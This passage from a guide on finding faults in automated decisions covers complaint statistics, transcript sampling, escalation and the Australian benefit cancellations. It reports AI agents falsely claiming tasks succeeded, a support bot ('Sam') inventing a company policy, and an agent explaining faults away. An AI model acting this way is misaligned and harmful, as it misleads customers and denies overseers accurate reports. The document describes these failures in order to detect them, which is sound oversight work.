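Real cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. A post on a consumer forum can prompt five people to ring on the same day about an old problem, and two members of one household may complain separately. These clusters make false alarms more common than the table's figures. Before adopting a rule, a firm can test it on last year's log to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

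Analysts can fool themselves by inventing a category after seeing the cases. If an analyst browses the log and notices that three complainants this month were plumbers, the 1.4% figure does not apply, because three nurses or three people with the same first name would have been just as striking. The analyst can then add "plumbers" to the list of categories and count next month's complaints, leaving out the original three. If the possible harm is serious, it's better to investigate straight away, even though the pattern may be a coincidence.

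### The proportional reporting ratio

The Poisson calculation requires a normal monthly average, which a firm may not have for a new product or a group it has just started to track. Drug safety regulators have a similar problem because they often do not know how many people took a medicine. One of their methods, the proportional reporting ratio, uses only the reports themselves. It divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction by the same share for all other drugs.

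A firm can replace the drug with a group of customers and the reaction with a type of complaint. These invented figures continue the example, with the 10 calls about wrong decisions from people who had just moved:

| | About a wrong decision | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who have just moved | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All other customers | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Wrong decisions make up 10/20, or 50%, of the complaints from customers who have just moved, and 25/500, or 5%, of everyone else's:

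proportional reporting ratio = 50% ÷ 5% = 10

A ratio of 1 would mean the two groups complain about wrong decisions in the same proportion. Before the fault, customers who had just moved would have made about 0.5 such complaints out of 10.5, giving a ratio of 0.95.

A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected from the totals alone, and chance alone produces a value above 4 slightly less than one time in 20. Here it is about 62. The minimum of three reports matters because the ratio can vary widely when numbers are small. If a group's only complaint all month concerned a wrong decision, its ratio would be 20.

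Some groups of customers complain more than others about everything, but this doesn't affect the ratio. If people who had just moved were twice as likely to call about anything, both numbers in their row would double and the ratio would stay at 10.

The ratio can also be misleading. If a removals discount went wrong and the same group made 100 other complaints instead of 10, the share about wrong decisions would fall to 9% and the ratio to 1.8, below the usual cut-off. The fault would still be harming just as many people. A fault that affected all customers equally would leave every group's ratio near 1, so the firm also needs to watch the total to detect this kind of fault.

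### Comparing complaints with the customer base

A firm usually knows how many customers it has in each group, so it can also compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of the decisions. Customers who have just moved account for 2% of the supplier's decisions but 29% of the complaints about wrong ones (10 of 35), which is about 14 times their share of decisions. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a comparison can prove.

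Some of the excess might arise because these customers are quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues show that it is enough to put a limit on this. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and makes at most b times as many reports per wrong decision as customers in general, then:

the group's error rate ÷ the overall error rate ≥ β ÷ b

Suppose these customers are at most twice as likely as usual to report an error when one occurs. Their error rate is then at least 14 ÷ 2, or 7, times the overall rate. In this invented example, the true figure is about 14. The firm has to estimate b, perhaps by phoning a random sample of customers and asking whether anything had gone wrong. Differences in reporting would explain the whole excess only if these customers were 14 times as likely as usual to report an error.

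Dai and colleagues also address repeated checking of a log, which makes a false alarm more likely. One of their tests works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group is over-represented by exactly the factor that the analyst has decided to tolerate. If the group is at or below that level, the gambler cannot expect to profit, however long the betting goes on. A large profit is therefore evidence that the group is above that level, and the analyst can check for one after every report.

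They tried this on American reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and accepted a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Because there were 29 groups, the gambler had to turn £1 into £290 (29 ÷ 0.1) before they flagged any group. With a tolerated factor of 2, this test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The other tests and stricter factors they tried needed between 34 and 111 reports. Later research confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

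The researchers were working in hindsight and already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that in real life, published case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the search. Frontline staff can prompt a search in a firm in the same way. Statistical methods can compare 200 categories, but someone first has to notice that moving home might matter.

Dai and colleagues found that allowing for many groups added little delay. The delay would also be short for the energy supplier, which would need to wait for five cases instead of three to keep the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5% across 200 categories. With ten calls a month, the third would arrive after about nine days on average and the fifth after about 15. The delay would be much longer for a small group, because these tests tend to flag the larger of two equally over-represented groups first. A firm with a few dozen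 customers who use a wheelchair-accessible meter should probably read every complaint from them, since it may never receive enough for a count to reveal a pattern.

None of these calculations identifies a cause. Customers who have just moved may be over-represented because the software is faulty, because a leaflet gave them the wrong date, or because fraudsters often claim to have moved. Cofone and Strandburg point out that using uneven error rates only to prompt questions avoids many of the difficulties of treating them as proof of discrimination. A firm should likewise treat an internal alarm only as a reason to investigate.

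### Concluding too much from one error

The call handler who found the apostrophe fault might wrongly conclude that the supplier's software is useless. Staff are especially prone to this mistake because they hear mainly from customers who dispute decisions. In a normal month the supplier makes 100 wrong decisions, and about 25 of those customers ring. If 1% of the 19,900 customers with correct decisions also ring to dispute them, that adds 199 calls. About one dispute in nine is then justified, although only one decision in 200 is wrong. A handler who took the share of justified disputes as the software's error rate would overestimate it more than twentyfold.

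People can also carry their doubts from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care the state had cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make calculation errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

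The gap of about half a point appeared again when the articles concerned social security and benefit fraud. It also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology, and scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference to it. Longoni and colleagues favour the explanation that people see algorithms as similar to one another, so they treat one failure as evidence about all of them. When participants were told that the systems differed, the effect disappeared.

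The participants were members of the public answering surveys, not staff who use a system every day. The studies also concern doubts about a system other than the one that failed, so they don't show how far people do or should lower their opinion of the failed system. But they suggest that a general course on how AI works may not prevent the mistake. It may be more useful to tell staff that the address check and the credit score come from different suppliers and fail for different reasons.

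Staff may also read too much into an AI's failure at a task that is easy for humans. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper which found that people do this. If a chatbot miscounts the days until a bill is due, for example, staff may assume that it can't be trusted to explain a tariff either. They can only find out whether it can by checking some of its explanations.

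Staff who believe the software is broken may reject its correct decisions too. If they tell customers, they can do more damage. Longoni and colleagues warn that generalising in this way may put people off applying for public services at all. The note "the matching software doesn't work" is also much less useful to an engineer than "the match seems to fail when there's an apostrophe in the surname".

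An error in one system sometimes casts doubt on another. If the supplier's fraud check reads the same surname field as its discount software, Mr D'Souza may soon fail that check too. The handler is unlikely to know which systems share the field, so they should ask in their note to the engineer.

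## When an AI agent answers first and staff see only some cases

The energy supplier's log works only if wrongly treated customers reach a person. Many firms now let an AI agent (a chatbot or voice system built on a language model) answer first. Staff then see only the conversations it passes on, usually because the customer asks for a person or the agent can't finish the task. Some agents can also act for the firm, for example by issuing a refund.

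Suppose the supplier installs an AI agent that answers customers first. As before, the software wrongly treats 40 customers who have just moved home, and 10 of them make contact. If the agent passes an average of three of those ten cases to staff, an alarm set at three cases a month will catch the fault in 58% of months, down from 99.7%. Staff also see fewer cases in normal months, so the supplier can lower the alarm to two cases. That would catch the fault in 80% of months, with about two false alarms a month across the 200 categories.

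Even 80% is optimistic, because the three cases are not a random selection. If the agent tells customers that the discount "can take until March to appear", those who believe it will leave, and staff will hear from those who argue. Staff will therefore see fewer cases of a fault if the agent is better at explaining it away.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model. Staff see every case when the agent drafts replies for them to approve, though a busy employee may approve the drafts without reading them.

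### What firms count as resolved

A customer who leaves with a wrong answer can improve an AI agent's resolution figures. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, distinguishes two kinds of resolution in *Autonomous Resolution*. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, while a "soft" one only requires the customer to leave without asking for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a user called bosbeest challenged the assumption behind soft resolutions. Intercom replied that it bills a conversation as a resolution if the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help.

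Some of Intercom's business customers have noticed the problem. One asked in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) for a count of people who open a new conversation within a set time, and pointed out that even a customer who confirms a solution may later find it didn't work. Another asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) whether anyone tracks customers who give up on the chat and try another route. That user said Intercom does deduct a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation.

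A recontact rate is useful, provided it links chats, calls and emails from the same person. It will pick up customers whose refunds never arrive but miss those who were wrongly told that no refund was due, because they have no reason to come back.

### Failures that users never mention

The largest study of such silence concerns general chat. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found failures in 63% of them. Users gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failed conversations and made the problem plain in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

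The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and AI models labelled them. Two of those models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 94% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and how visibly. Their labels were therefore consistent, but two models can make the same mistakes. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation. Satisfied people also leave without saying anything, so the models may have labelled some successes as failures.

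To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the user's message in 2,000 of the conversations where the user had sent only one. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about invisibility is weaker than it looks, because no user was there to read the new answers and complain about them. In the original conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible.

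The 63% figure should not be applied to customer service. ChatGPT's users wanted stories, code and translations, and a story that misses the point counts as a failure even though nobody lost money. A supplier's agent answers a narrower range of questions, often using the firm's own documents. Its customers also have more reason to come back, since a missing £150 eventually shows up on a bill. Many of the failures in the study may have been isolated mistakes. The study covers typed chat, and according to the paper, its method would need recalibrating for voice agents.

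A lack of complaints is probably poor evidence of success here too, because a customer can spot a wrong answer only by knowing something about the right one.

### How Cursor's customers found out

In April 2025, "Sam", the support bot for the coding tool Cursor, invented a login policy. Cursor's customers were unusually good at sharing their experiences with each other. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, quotes the bot's claim to one of them that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". The customer posted about it on Reddit. Other users believed the policy was real, called it "asinine" and announced that they were cancelling. About three hours later, the company replied that no such policy existed.

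Customers made the answer public, but they learned that it was false only when someone at the company read their posts. The same reply was already in the company's own inbox. In a Register report carried by Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, co-founder Michael Truell says the company used AI as the "first filter" for support emails and now labels those replies as AI. The logouts seem to have come from a timing bug that affected people with slow connections.

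Cursor's customers are programmers who read the same forums, so they can find out when several of them have had the same reply. An energy supplier's customers are less likely to find this out. Potts and Sudhof also found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that an answer is wrong and tend to object. But even programmers sometimes just leave. Goldman quotes one Cursor customer who stopped using the product after receiving the same canned response several times, probably from an AI.

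An employee who read a few dozen of the emails the bot, Sam, sent that week might have asked where the policy came from. They would have needed to read Sam's answers as well as the complaints, and to know the company's actual rules.

### Reading a random sample of transcripts

The most direct way to find errors in the cases staff don't see is to read a sample of them. An AI agent has an advantage over a telephone line here because it leaves a full written record, including odd details that a call handler might not have noted.

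Suppose the supplier's agent has 20,000 conversations a month and gives a wrong answer in 40 of them, or 0.2%. All 40 are among the 400 conversations with customers who have just moved, so the fault affects 10% of that group. If a share p of conversations contains the fault, the chance that n random transcripts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

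n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.002, n is about 1,500. With p at 0.1, it is 29.

| Transcripts drawn from | Share with the fault | Needed to see it once | Needed to see it three times | Needed to notice it once, if readers overlook 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.2% | about 1,500 | about 3,150 | about 2,500 |
| Customers who have just moved | 10% | 29 | 61 | 49 |

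Each figure gives a 95% chance. At three minutes each, 1,500 transcripts would take 75 hours to read, and 29 would take about an hour and a half. The last column matters because a wrong answer from a language model usually reads well. People reading the transcripts need the current rules beside them, and they should look up what the software decided instead of judging whether the reply sounds right.

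The smaller sample works only if someone already suspects the group. A firm with no suspicion could sort its conversations into 50 groups and read 29 from each, or 1,450 in total. That is almost as much work as reading a random 1,500, but it is much better at finding faults in small groups. If a fault affected 10% of a group that made up only 0.5% of conversations, a random sample would need about 6,000 transcripts.

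Managers tend to read too much into a clean sample. If staff read 500 random transcripts and find no errors, a fault could still affect about 0.6% of conversations (roughly 3 ÷ 500), or 120 out of 20,000 a month.

Fifty employees could cover the 1,500 transcripts by reading 30 each a month, which would take each of them an hour and a half. They should enter what they find in the shared log. They would also see conversations that went well, not only the ones the agent couldn't finish.

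### Checking the automated checker

A language model can read all 20,000 transcripts, sort them by topic and pick out the customers who mention moving home. Staff can then draw their sample of 29 from that group. Once someone has found a wrong answer, the model can search for similar ones.

An AI checker is less reliable when a firm only asks it whether conversations went well. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker for an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch of conversations, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the checker had caught two. In another batch of 100, the checker flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The checker scored the agent on how well it understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. A reply that gave the wrong price in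 a friendly tone might score well on all three. This was one system, and a checker given better questions could do better.

Some checkers make the same mistake as soft resolutions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a set of questions about whether the agent resolved the issue. One criterion is that the customer acknowledges the resolution with a word such as "okay" or "thanks", but a customer who has just been misled may well say the same.

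Agents can also report that they have done something when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. False reports of success made up 44–52% of failures where only the agent could act on the customer's account, and 3% where the simulated customer could check the result, although the tasks differed in other ways too. In a separate test with personal apps, AI checkers took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the agent had succeeded.

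Staff can't reliably catch promised refunds that were never paid by reading conversations, however many they read, but a simple program can. If the agent promised a refund on Monday, the program checks the payment records for it on Wednesday. The program won't detect refunds that the agent wrongly refused, because there is no promised payment to look for.

Suppliers often report how often a checker agrees with people. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports agreement of 76–92% on objective criteria for one customer service agent, and around 60% on subjective ones such as frustration. The agreement rate is nearly useless for rare faults. If 0.2% of conversations contain a fault, a checker that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reader 99.8% of the time.

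Flagged conversations don't show how many wrong answers the checker missed, so it is better to have staff also read a random sample of the conversations it approved. Suppose the checker flags 400 of the 20,000 conversations, and staff confirm that 100 of those contain a wrong answer. They then read 300 of the 19,600 it approved and find three more wrong answers. At that rate of 1%, the checker has probably missed about 196 wrong answers and caught only a third of the total. The estimate is rough, because three cases in 300 are compatible with anything from about 40 to 570 missed wrong answers. But even the low end of that range is enough to refute a supplier's claim that the checker catches 95% of them.

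The readers should judge each transcript before they see the checker's verdict, or automation bias will affect their judgements too. They should also repeat the exercise when the agent or the checker changes. Potts and Sudhof could use labelling models far more capable than the chatbots they were judging, and they acknowledge that firms monitoring the latest models will find this harder. If the same model answers customers and checks the answers, it may misread a tariff and then approve the wrong answer because it misreads the tariff again.

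### California's right to a human agent

From 1 January 2027, customers in California will have a right to ask large companies for a person. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the law, says everyone has complaints about failing to get simple needs resolved, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

The law, as published in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to request a person. They must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would likely think it was human. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law,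 with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It exempts some services, including most hospital communications and credit reporting agencies.

This lets the organisation see only some of the errors it was missing, because the customer has to ask. The seven customers who accepted the agent's story about March have the same right as the three who didn't, but no reason to use it. The disclosure rule may help a little more, since people who know a reply came from AI might be more likely to doubt it. Cursor's customers would have gained little from either rule. The company's annual revenue had reached only about $100 million, according to Goldman, and the 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, which is how Sam replied.

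The law also sets no rules for what the employee does next, so a business doesn't have to record what the chatbot told the customer or look for others who were told the same thing. An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), would have required businesses to keep a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach a person, but legislators removed that requirement.

If an employee just fixes the bill and takes the next call, the firm can comply in full and still learn nothing from the error. Staff who take over from an AI agent should therefore have its transcript on screen and ask the customer, "What did the chatbot tell you?" If the chatbot was wrong, they should log both the missing discount and the explanation that nearly stopped the customer from asking about it.

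## Escalation: from a staff member's note to an investigation

When Mrs O'Brien's winter discount is missing, the call handler must get her the £150 and also escalate the suspected fault, which means passing it to people with the duty and power to investigate it. The supplier should record the two jobs separately. Her case closes when the money reaches her account, perhaps that afternoon, but the fault report should stay open until someone knows why the software missed her and whether it is missing other people.

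### How quiet fixes hide a fault

Suppose a fault wrongly refuses the discount to 40 customers a month, and ten of them ring. Ten different handlers each correct one account within minutes. The callers are happy, the complaint figures don't change, and managers see a team that solves problems on the first call. The other 30 customers lose £4,500 between them every month. If the handlers had not resolved the calls so well, there might have been ten formal complaints, which might have led someone to investigate the cause.

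Smaller firms settle some problems informally before they become complaints, so their complaint figures can miss recurring problems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, added this warning to its *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) in July 2026. The FCA suggests listening to a sample of calls or asking staff to talk through recent cases where customers seemed confused or unhappy.

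Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, corrected thousands of decisions one at a time, though these were made by people rather than software. Between April 2022 and July 2024, employment service providers, the outside organisations that help job seekers find work, reported 18,170 persistent failures to meet requirements. Services Australia overturned 27% of these, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Some job seekers had turned up on the wrong date or at the wrong place.

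Not all of these were the provider's mistake, since a job seeker may have mentioned an illness for the first time on the phone. But a provider that never hears about the overturned decisions has no reason to do anything differently. The Ombudsman recommended that the employment department, DEWR, review the overturn rates and tell providers the results.

### A note that takes two minutes

The software can fill in the case number, the date, the decision and its own version number. That leaves four things for the handler to type:

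| Field | What the handler writes about Mrs O'Brien |
|---|---|
| Outcome | No winter discount, but her award letter shows she qualifies |
| Suspected cause | The apostrophe? We have O'Brien, the government list has OBRIEN |
| Shared circumstance | Anyone with an apostrophe in their surname |
| Harm | £150. She is on a prepayment meter and has turned the heating off |

Staff should be able to answer "don't know" for the cause and the shared circumstance. The form should also include the harm field, which is easy to leave out, because without it the person reading the note can't tell that this customer is cold.

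The firm should ask for very little proof when staff report a suspected error, because extra work puts people off objecting, as Beck and colleagues found. If the form is too demanding, most reports will come from the same two or three conscientious people, while everyone else discusses the software's faults only among themselves.

NASA has collected similar reports in aviation since 1976 through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report an incident, however minor it seems. The system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, put the total in April 2026 at over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 arriving each month. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the aviation regulator asked NASA to run the system because people would be reluctant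 to trust a body that could also punish them. A firm can similarly send fault reports to a team outside the reporter's line of management, which removes the reporter's name before passing the reports on.

According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received over 100,000 reports in 2023 and issued 243 alert notices. That is roughly one alert for every 400 reports, so a firm need not be alarmed if most of its staff's notes lead to nothing by themselves. NASA took the growth in reports as a good sign. It may be one, but comparisons with 2020 exaggerate the growth because the pandemic had grounded so many flights.

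According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA's job is to get the information in aviation safety reports to authorities who can investigate. NASA does not check whether the reports are true. A firm that copies the reporting form also needs people to investigate what its staff report.

Even a good reporting system misses a lot. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events in which care harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Reviewers found the events by reading medical records, and staff often hadn't realised they should report them. If call handlers reported at that rate, ten calls about the same fault would produce one or two notes. A firm can estimate its own rate by checking how many of 50 decisions it has already corrected have a matching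 fault report.

### Who picks the note up

All notes should go into one shared log, including those from the complaints team, the debt collectors and whoever reads the AI agent's transcripts. The debt collectors may be the first to notice the apostrophe fault, because they chase people for the £150 they should never have owed. The firm has to decide which details each team can see, since a debt collector doesn't need to know about a customer's illness. If two teams discover months later that they were investigating the same fault, the shared log has failed. When analysts merge duplicate notes, they should record how many there were, so that a fault reported ten times doesn't look as if it was reported once.

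Each report then needs a named person as its owner, rather than a shared inbox, and a deputy for holidays. Someone close to the software will understand the fault sooner, but someone further away will find it easier to admit that the software is wrong. Either can work if they can call on an engineer's time without asking a favour. The most common sign of unclear ownership is that two people, asked separately who is dealing with a report, name each other.

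The owner sorts reports by how badly the fault could hurt one customer and how many customers it is likely to reach. The number of notes received is a poor guide to the second, as the single note about apostrophes shows. The energy supplier might start with these deadlines for a first answer, which are a matter of judgement:

| Harm to the worst-hit customer | Probably a few customers | Probably many customers |
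|---|---|---|
| Money or inconvenience the firm can easily put right | 10 working days | 3 working days |
| Loss of heating, housing or money for food | Same day | Same day, with an immediate decision on whether to pause |

Sorting has failed if nearly every report is rated "medium", or if reports become urgent only after a journalist asks about them. It also fails, less obviously, when staff judge a fault only by the harm it is doing today. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found a defect in the Australian benefits software that kept job seekers at risk of penalties for too long. The government had suspended job seekers' obligations because of Covid-19, so the defect would have seemed fairly harmless. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) acknowledges that the department mischaracterised it at the time. The obligations later returned,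 but DEWR did not release a fix until August 2023. This defect and a related one affected 1,165 people. Whoever gave it a low priority could have added a note to review it before obligations resumed.

The first answer can ask for more information ("We can't reproduce this, could you send another example?") or report progress ("We've found it and we're working out who else it affects"). If the owner misses the deadline, the report should go automatically to their manager. The firm can check whether the deadlines produce useful answers by reading 20 first answers. If they all arrived on time and all say "under review", staff are meeting the deadline without giving a useful answer.

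### When to pause the system

Staff can override a single decision, but the owner needs the power to stop the software from making more decisions of the same kind while someone investigates. The pause can be narrow. For example, the supplier could hold only refusals where the surname contains an apostrophe and let all other decisions go through.

The harder choice is how sure the owner has to be. Call the chance that the fault is real p, the harm it would do during the investigation L, and the cost of pausing C. On average, pausing is worthwhile if:

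p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose the apostrophe fault, if real, would wrongly refuse ten customers in the week it takes to investigate, costing them £1,500. Checking the held refusals by hand would cost £150 in staff time. The owner should pause if there is more than a 10% chance that the fault is real. The supplier could reduce the loss, L, by repaying the money later, but that wouldn't make up for a week without heating.

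This calculation works only if the firm counts its customers' losses as its own. The firm's accounts show a wrongly refused discount as a £150 saving, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will always find a reason to wait for more evidence.

It helps to let one person pause the software and require two to restart it. If nobody has paused it in several years, either the software is very reliable or staff are afraid to pause it. A yearly drill on a test copy would at least show whether the pause function works.

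### Telling the person who reported it

The last step is to reply to the handler who wrote the note. The reply might say, "You were right about the apostrophe. We've paused those refusals and added it to the list of known faults." A reply is just as important when the handler was wrong, because it should stop them telling customers about a fault that doesn't exist. Personal replies are better than a published list of outcomes if there are few enough reports. When replies stop, people who used to send reports will tend to stop too, although staff have other reasons for keeping quiet.

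### The UK rule on finding root causes

A rule in the FCA's handbook requires UK financial firms that handle complaints to take reasonable steps to identify and remedy "any recurring or systemic problems". They can do this by looking for causes that several complaints share, considering whether those causes also affect products that nobody has complained about, and correcting them where that is reasonable. Checking other products is the most useful of these steps for automated decisions, because the same faulty data field may feed several pieces of software.

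The FCA examined how 40 firms analysed the root causes of complaints, mainly by reading their documents. Each firm had at least 90 complaints taken to the Financial Ombudsman Service in three years, so they were not typical. Most had a written procedure for the analysis. Firms were more likely to act on the results when their plans named an owner and a deadline, but some appeared to treat a finished analysis as the goal. One firm's minutes recorded delays as a cause of complaints, with no sign that anyone acted on them. Another firm blamed a rise in complaints on human error and offered its staff support, without considering whether to improve its other controls or compensate customers.

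With automated decisions, it's better to ask whether the decision was correct before asking why it surprised the customer. The FCA recommends a technique called the Five Whys, in which an investigator keeps asking why until they reach an underlying cause. In its example, a lender declines a loan because the customer's credit score was too low. The investigator then asks why the customer had expected to qualify, and traces the problem to marketing materials that nobody had tested. That may well be right, but the investigator hasn't checked the score. An investigator who asked why it was too low might find that the software had read a blank income field as zero.

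### From knowledge to action in the Australian case

The Australian benefit cancellations show what happens when several parts of this escalation route are missing. The software was rule-based, but none of the delays described below depended on that.

The rules are called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Job seekers who miss appointments or other requirements collect demerits. After five demerits, and two checks on whether the requirements suit them, they enter a penalty zone. Their first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. A third meant cancellation, so they got nothing for four weeks and had to reapply. The software kept applying this last penalty automatically after the law changed.

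| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR what removing "must" from the law will change, and DEWR replies that existing processes will stay the same |
| April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue warn that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| Almost six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for legal advice on the problem |
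| March 2024 | DEWR receives the advice in draft |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's head pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27–28 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office, and a DEWR statistics release mentions the pause |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's head explains the problem to a Senate committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected |

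The best chance to prevent the error came a year before it began, when staff raised a concern that was then dropped. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that would have to apply the law, noticed that "must" was being removed from the draft and wrote that it was "critically important" to discuss the change. Services Australia and DEWR met four days later. DEWR then wrote in an email that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view.

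Someone could have kept it open by asking to see the change on a screen. A single test case would have made it obvious that officials had no way to record that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse but should keep the payment.

After the law changed, Services Australia had a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought it unlikely that this team would have picked up the cancellations, because its criteria called for something like evidence of poor administration. Everyone believed the automation matched the law, so a cancellation didn't look like poor administration. A reporting route that accepts only what staff can already show to be an error will miss errors that nobody has yet understood.

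The longest delay was the almost ten months between the lawyers' warning to DEWR and the pause in cancellations. DEWR's head told the Senate committee that it "became clear" in July 2024 that the cancellations might not be valid, and that the department then stopped them immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the Ombudsman's account, in which the draft advice had made the risk highly certain by March. Perhaps "clear" meant that the department had finally made up its mind. But it paused the cancellations two months before it had the final advice, so it did not need that advice to act.

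Nobody has published how many people lost their payments during those ten months. If the 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, were evenly spread, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and over 100 after the draft advice. By December 2025, DEWR had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of payments they had lost. An immediate pause would therefore have cost the government at most around A$500,000, even if all 350 cancellations had turned out to be justified.

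The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023 but was certain it should have acted well before July 2024. In his view, the department could have carried the risk itself but passed it on to job seekers, who were already living below the poverty line. According to the Ombudsman's second report, 46% of these job seekers were First Nations people, who made up 16% of those using the service.

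News of the pause was also slow to reach the people who needed it. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia sent a job seeker a letter warning that the next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not add the pause to its guidelines for employment service providers until June. A provider's employee who followed the guidelines when answering a job seeker in May would have described a penalty that no longer applied.

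### The further 45 cancellations

Another 45 people wrongly had their payments cancelled automatically after the pause. These cancellations came under a different section of the law, which applies when someone whose payment is on hold doesn't get back in touch within four weeks. DEWR did not pause that type of cancellation until 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman does not explain how the 45 cancellations happened. The July pause may not have covered them, or the software may have kept cancelling payments after the September pause.

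In the first case, DEWR had paused one kind of cancellation without checking related kinds. The FCA asks for this check when it tells firms to consider other products. In the second case, nobody had made sure that the pause worked. To guard against both problems, whoever orders a pause should list every way in which the software can produce the same harm, and then count those outcomes every day, since any count above zero means that part of the process is still running.

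The fault behind this other type of cancellation was older and probably much bigger. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces it to a change in December 2020, after which the software used the wrong dates to calculate the four weeks. DEWR found it only in September 2024, while making other changes to the system. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year. In the same statement, Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. That is over 300 times the number in the case that took DEWR ten months to pause, but it is a campaigning organisation's own estimate, and some of those people might have lost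 the payment under a lawful process too.

DEWR has since corrected the dates and rewritten the notices, and it resumed this type of cancellation on 26 October 2026. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's current head, Duggan, expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in the decisions where the law requires it.

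The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected to the October restart. One of their reasons was that people routinely wait more than three hours to reach the department's customer service line about unfair penalties. DEWR takes complaints on the same line, so some people affected by a new fault may hang up before a staff member can write a note about it.

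## A review culture in which staff speak and managers listen

The energy supplier could set up its short reporting form, with a named owner for every report, and find after six months that hardly anyone has used it. The software may be working well, or staff may be keeping quiet because they fear the consequences of reporting or think it will change nothing. *Can your employees really speak freely* (2016) lists embarrassment, isolation, poor ratings, lost promotions and dismissal among the things people fear. It argues that managers' usual remedies, such as staff surveys and all-staff feedback sessions, tend to fail because they reduce neither the fear nor the sense of futility.

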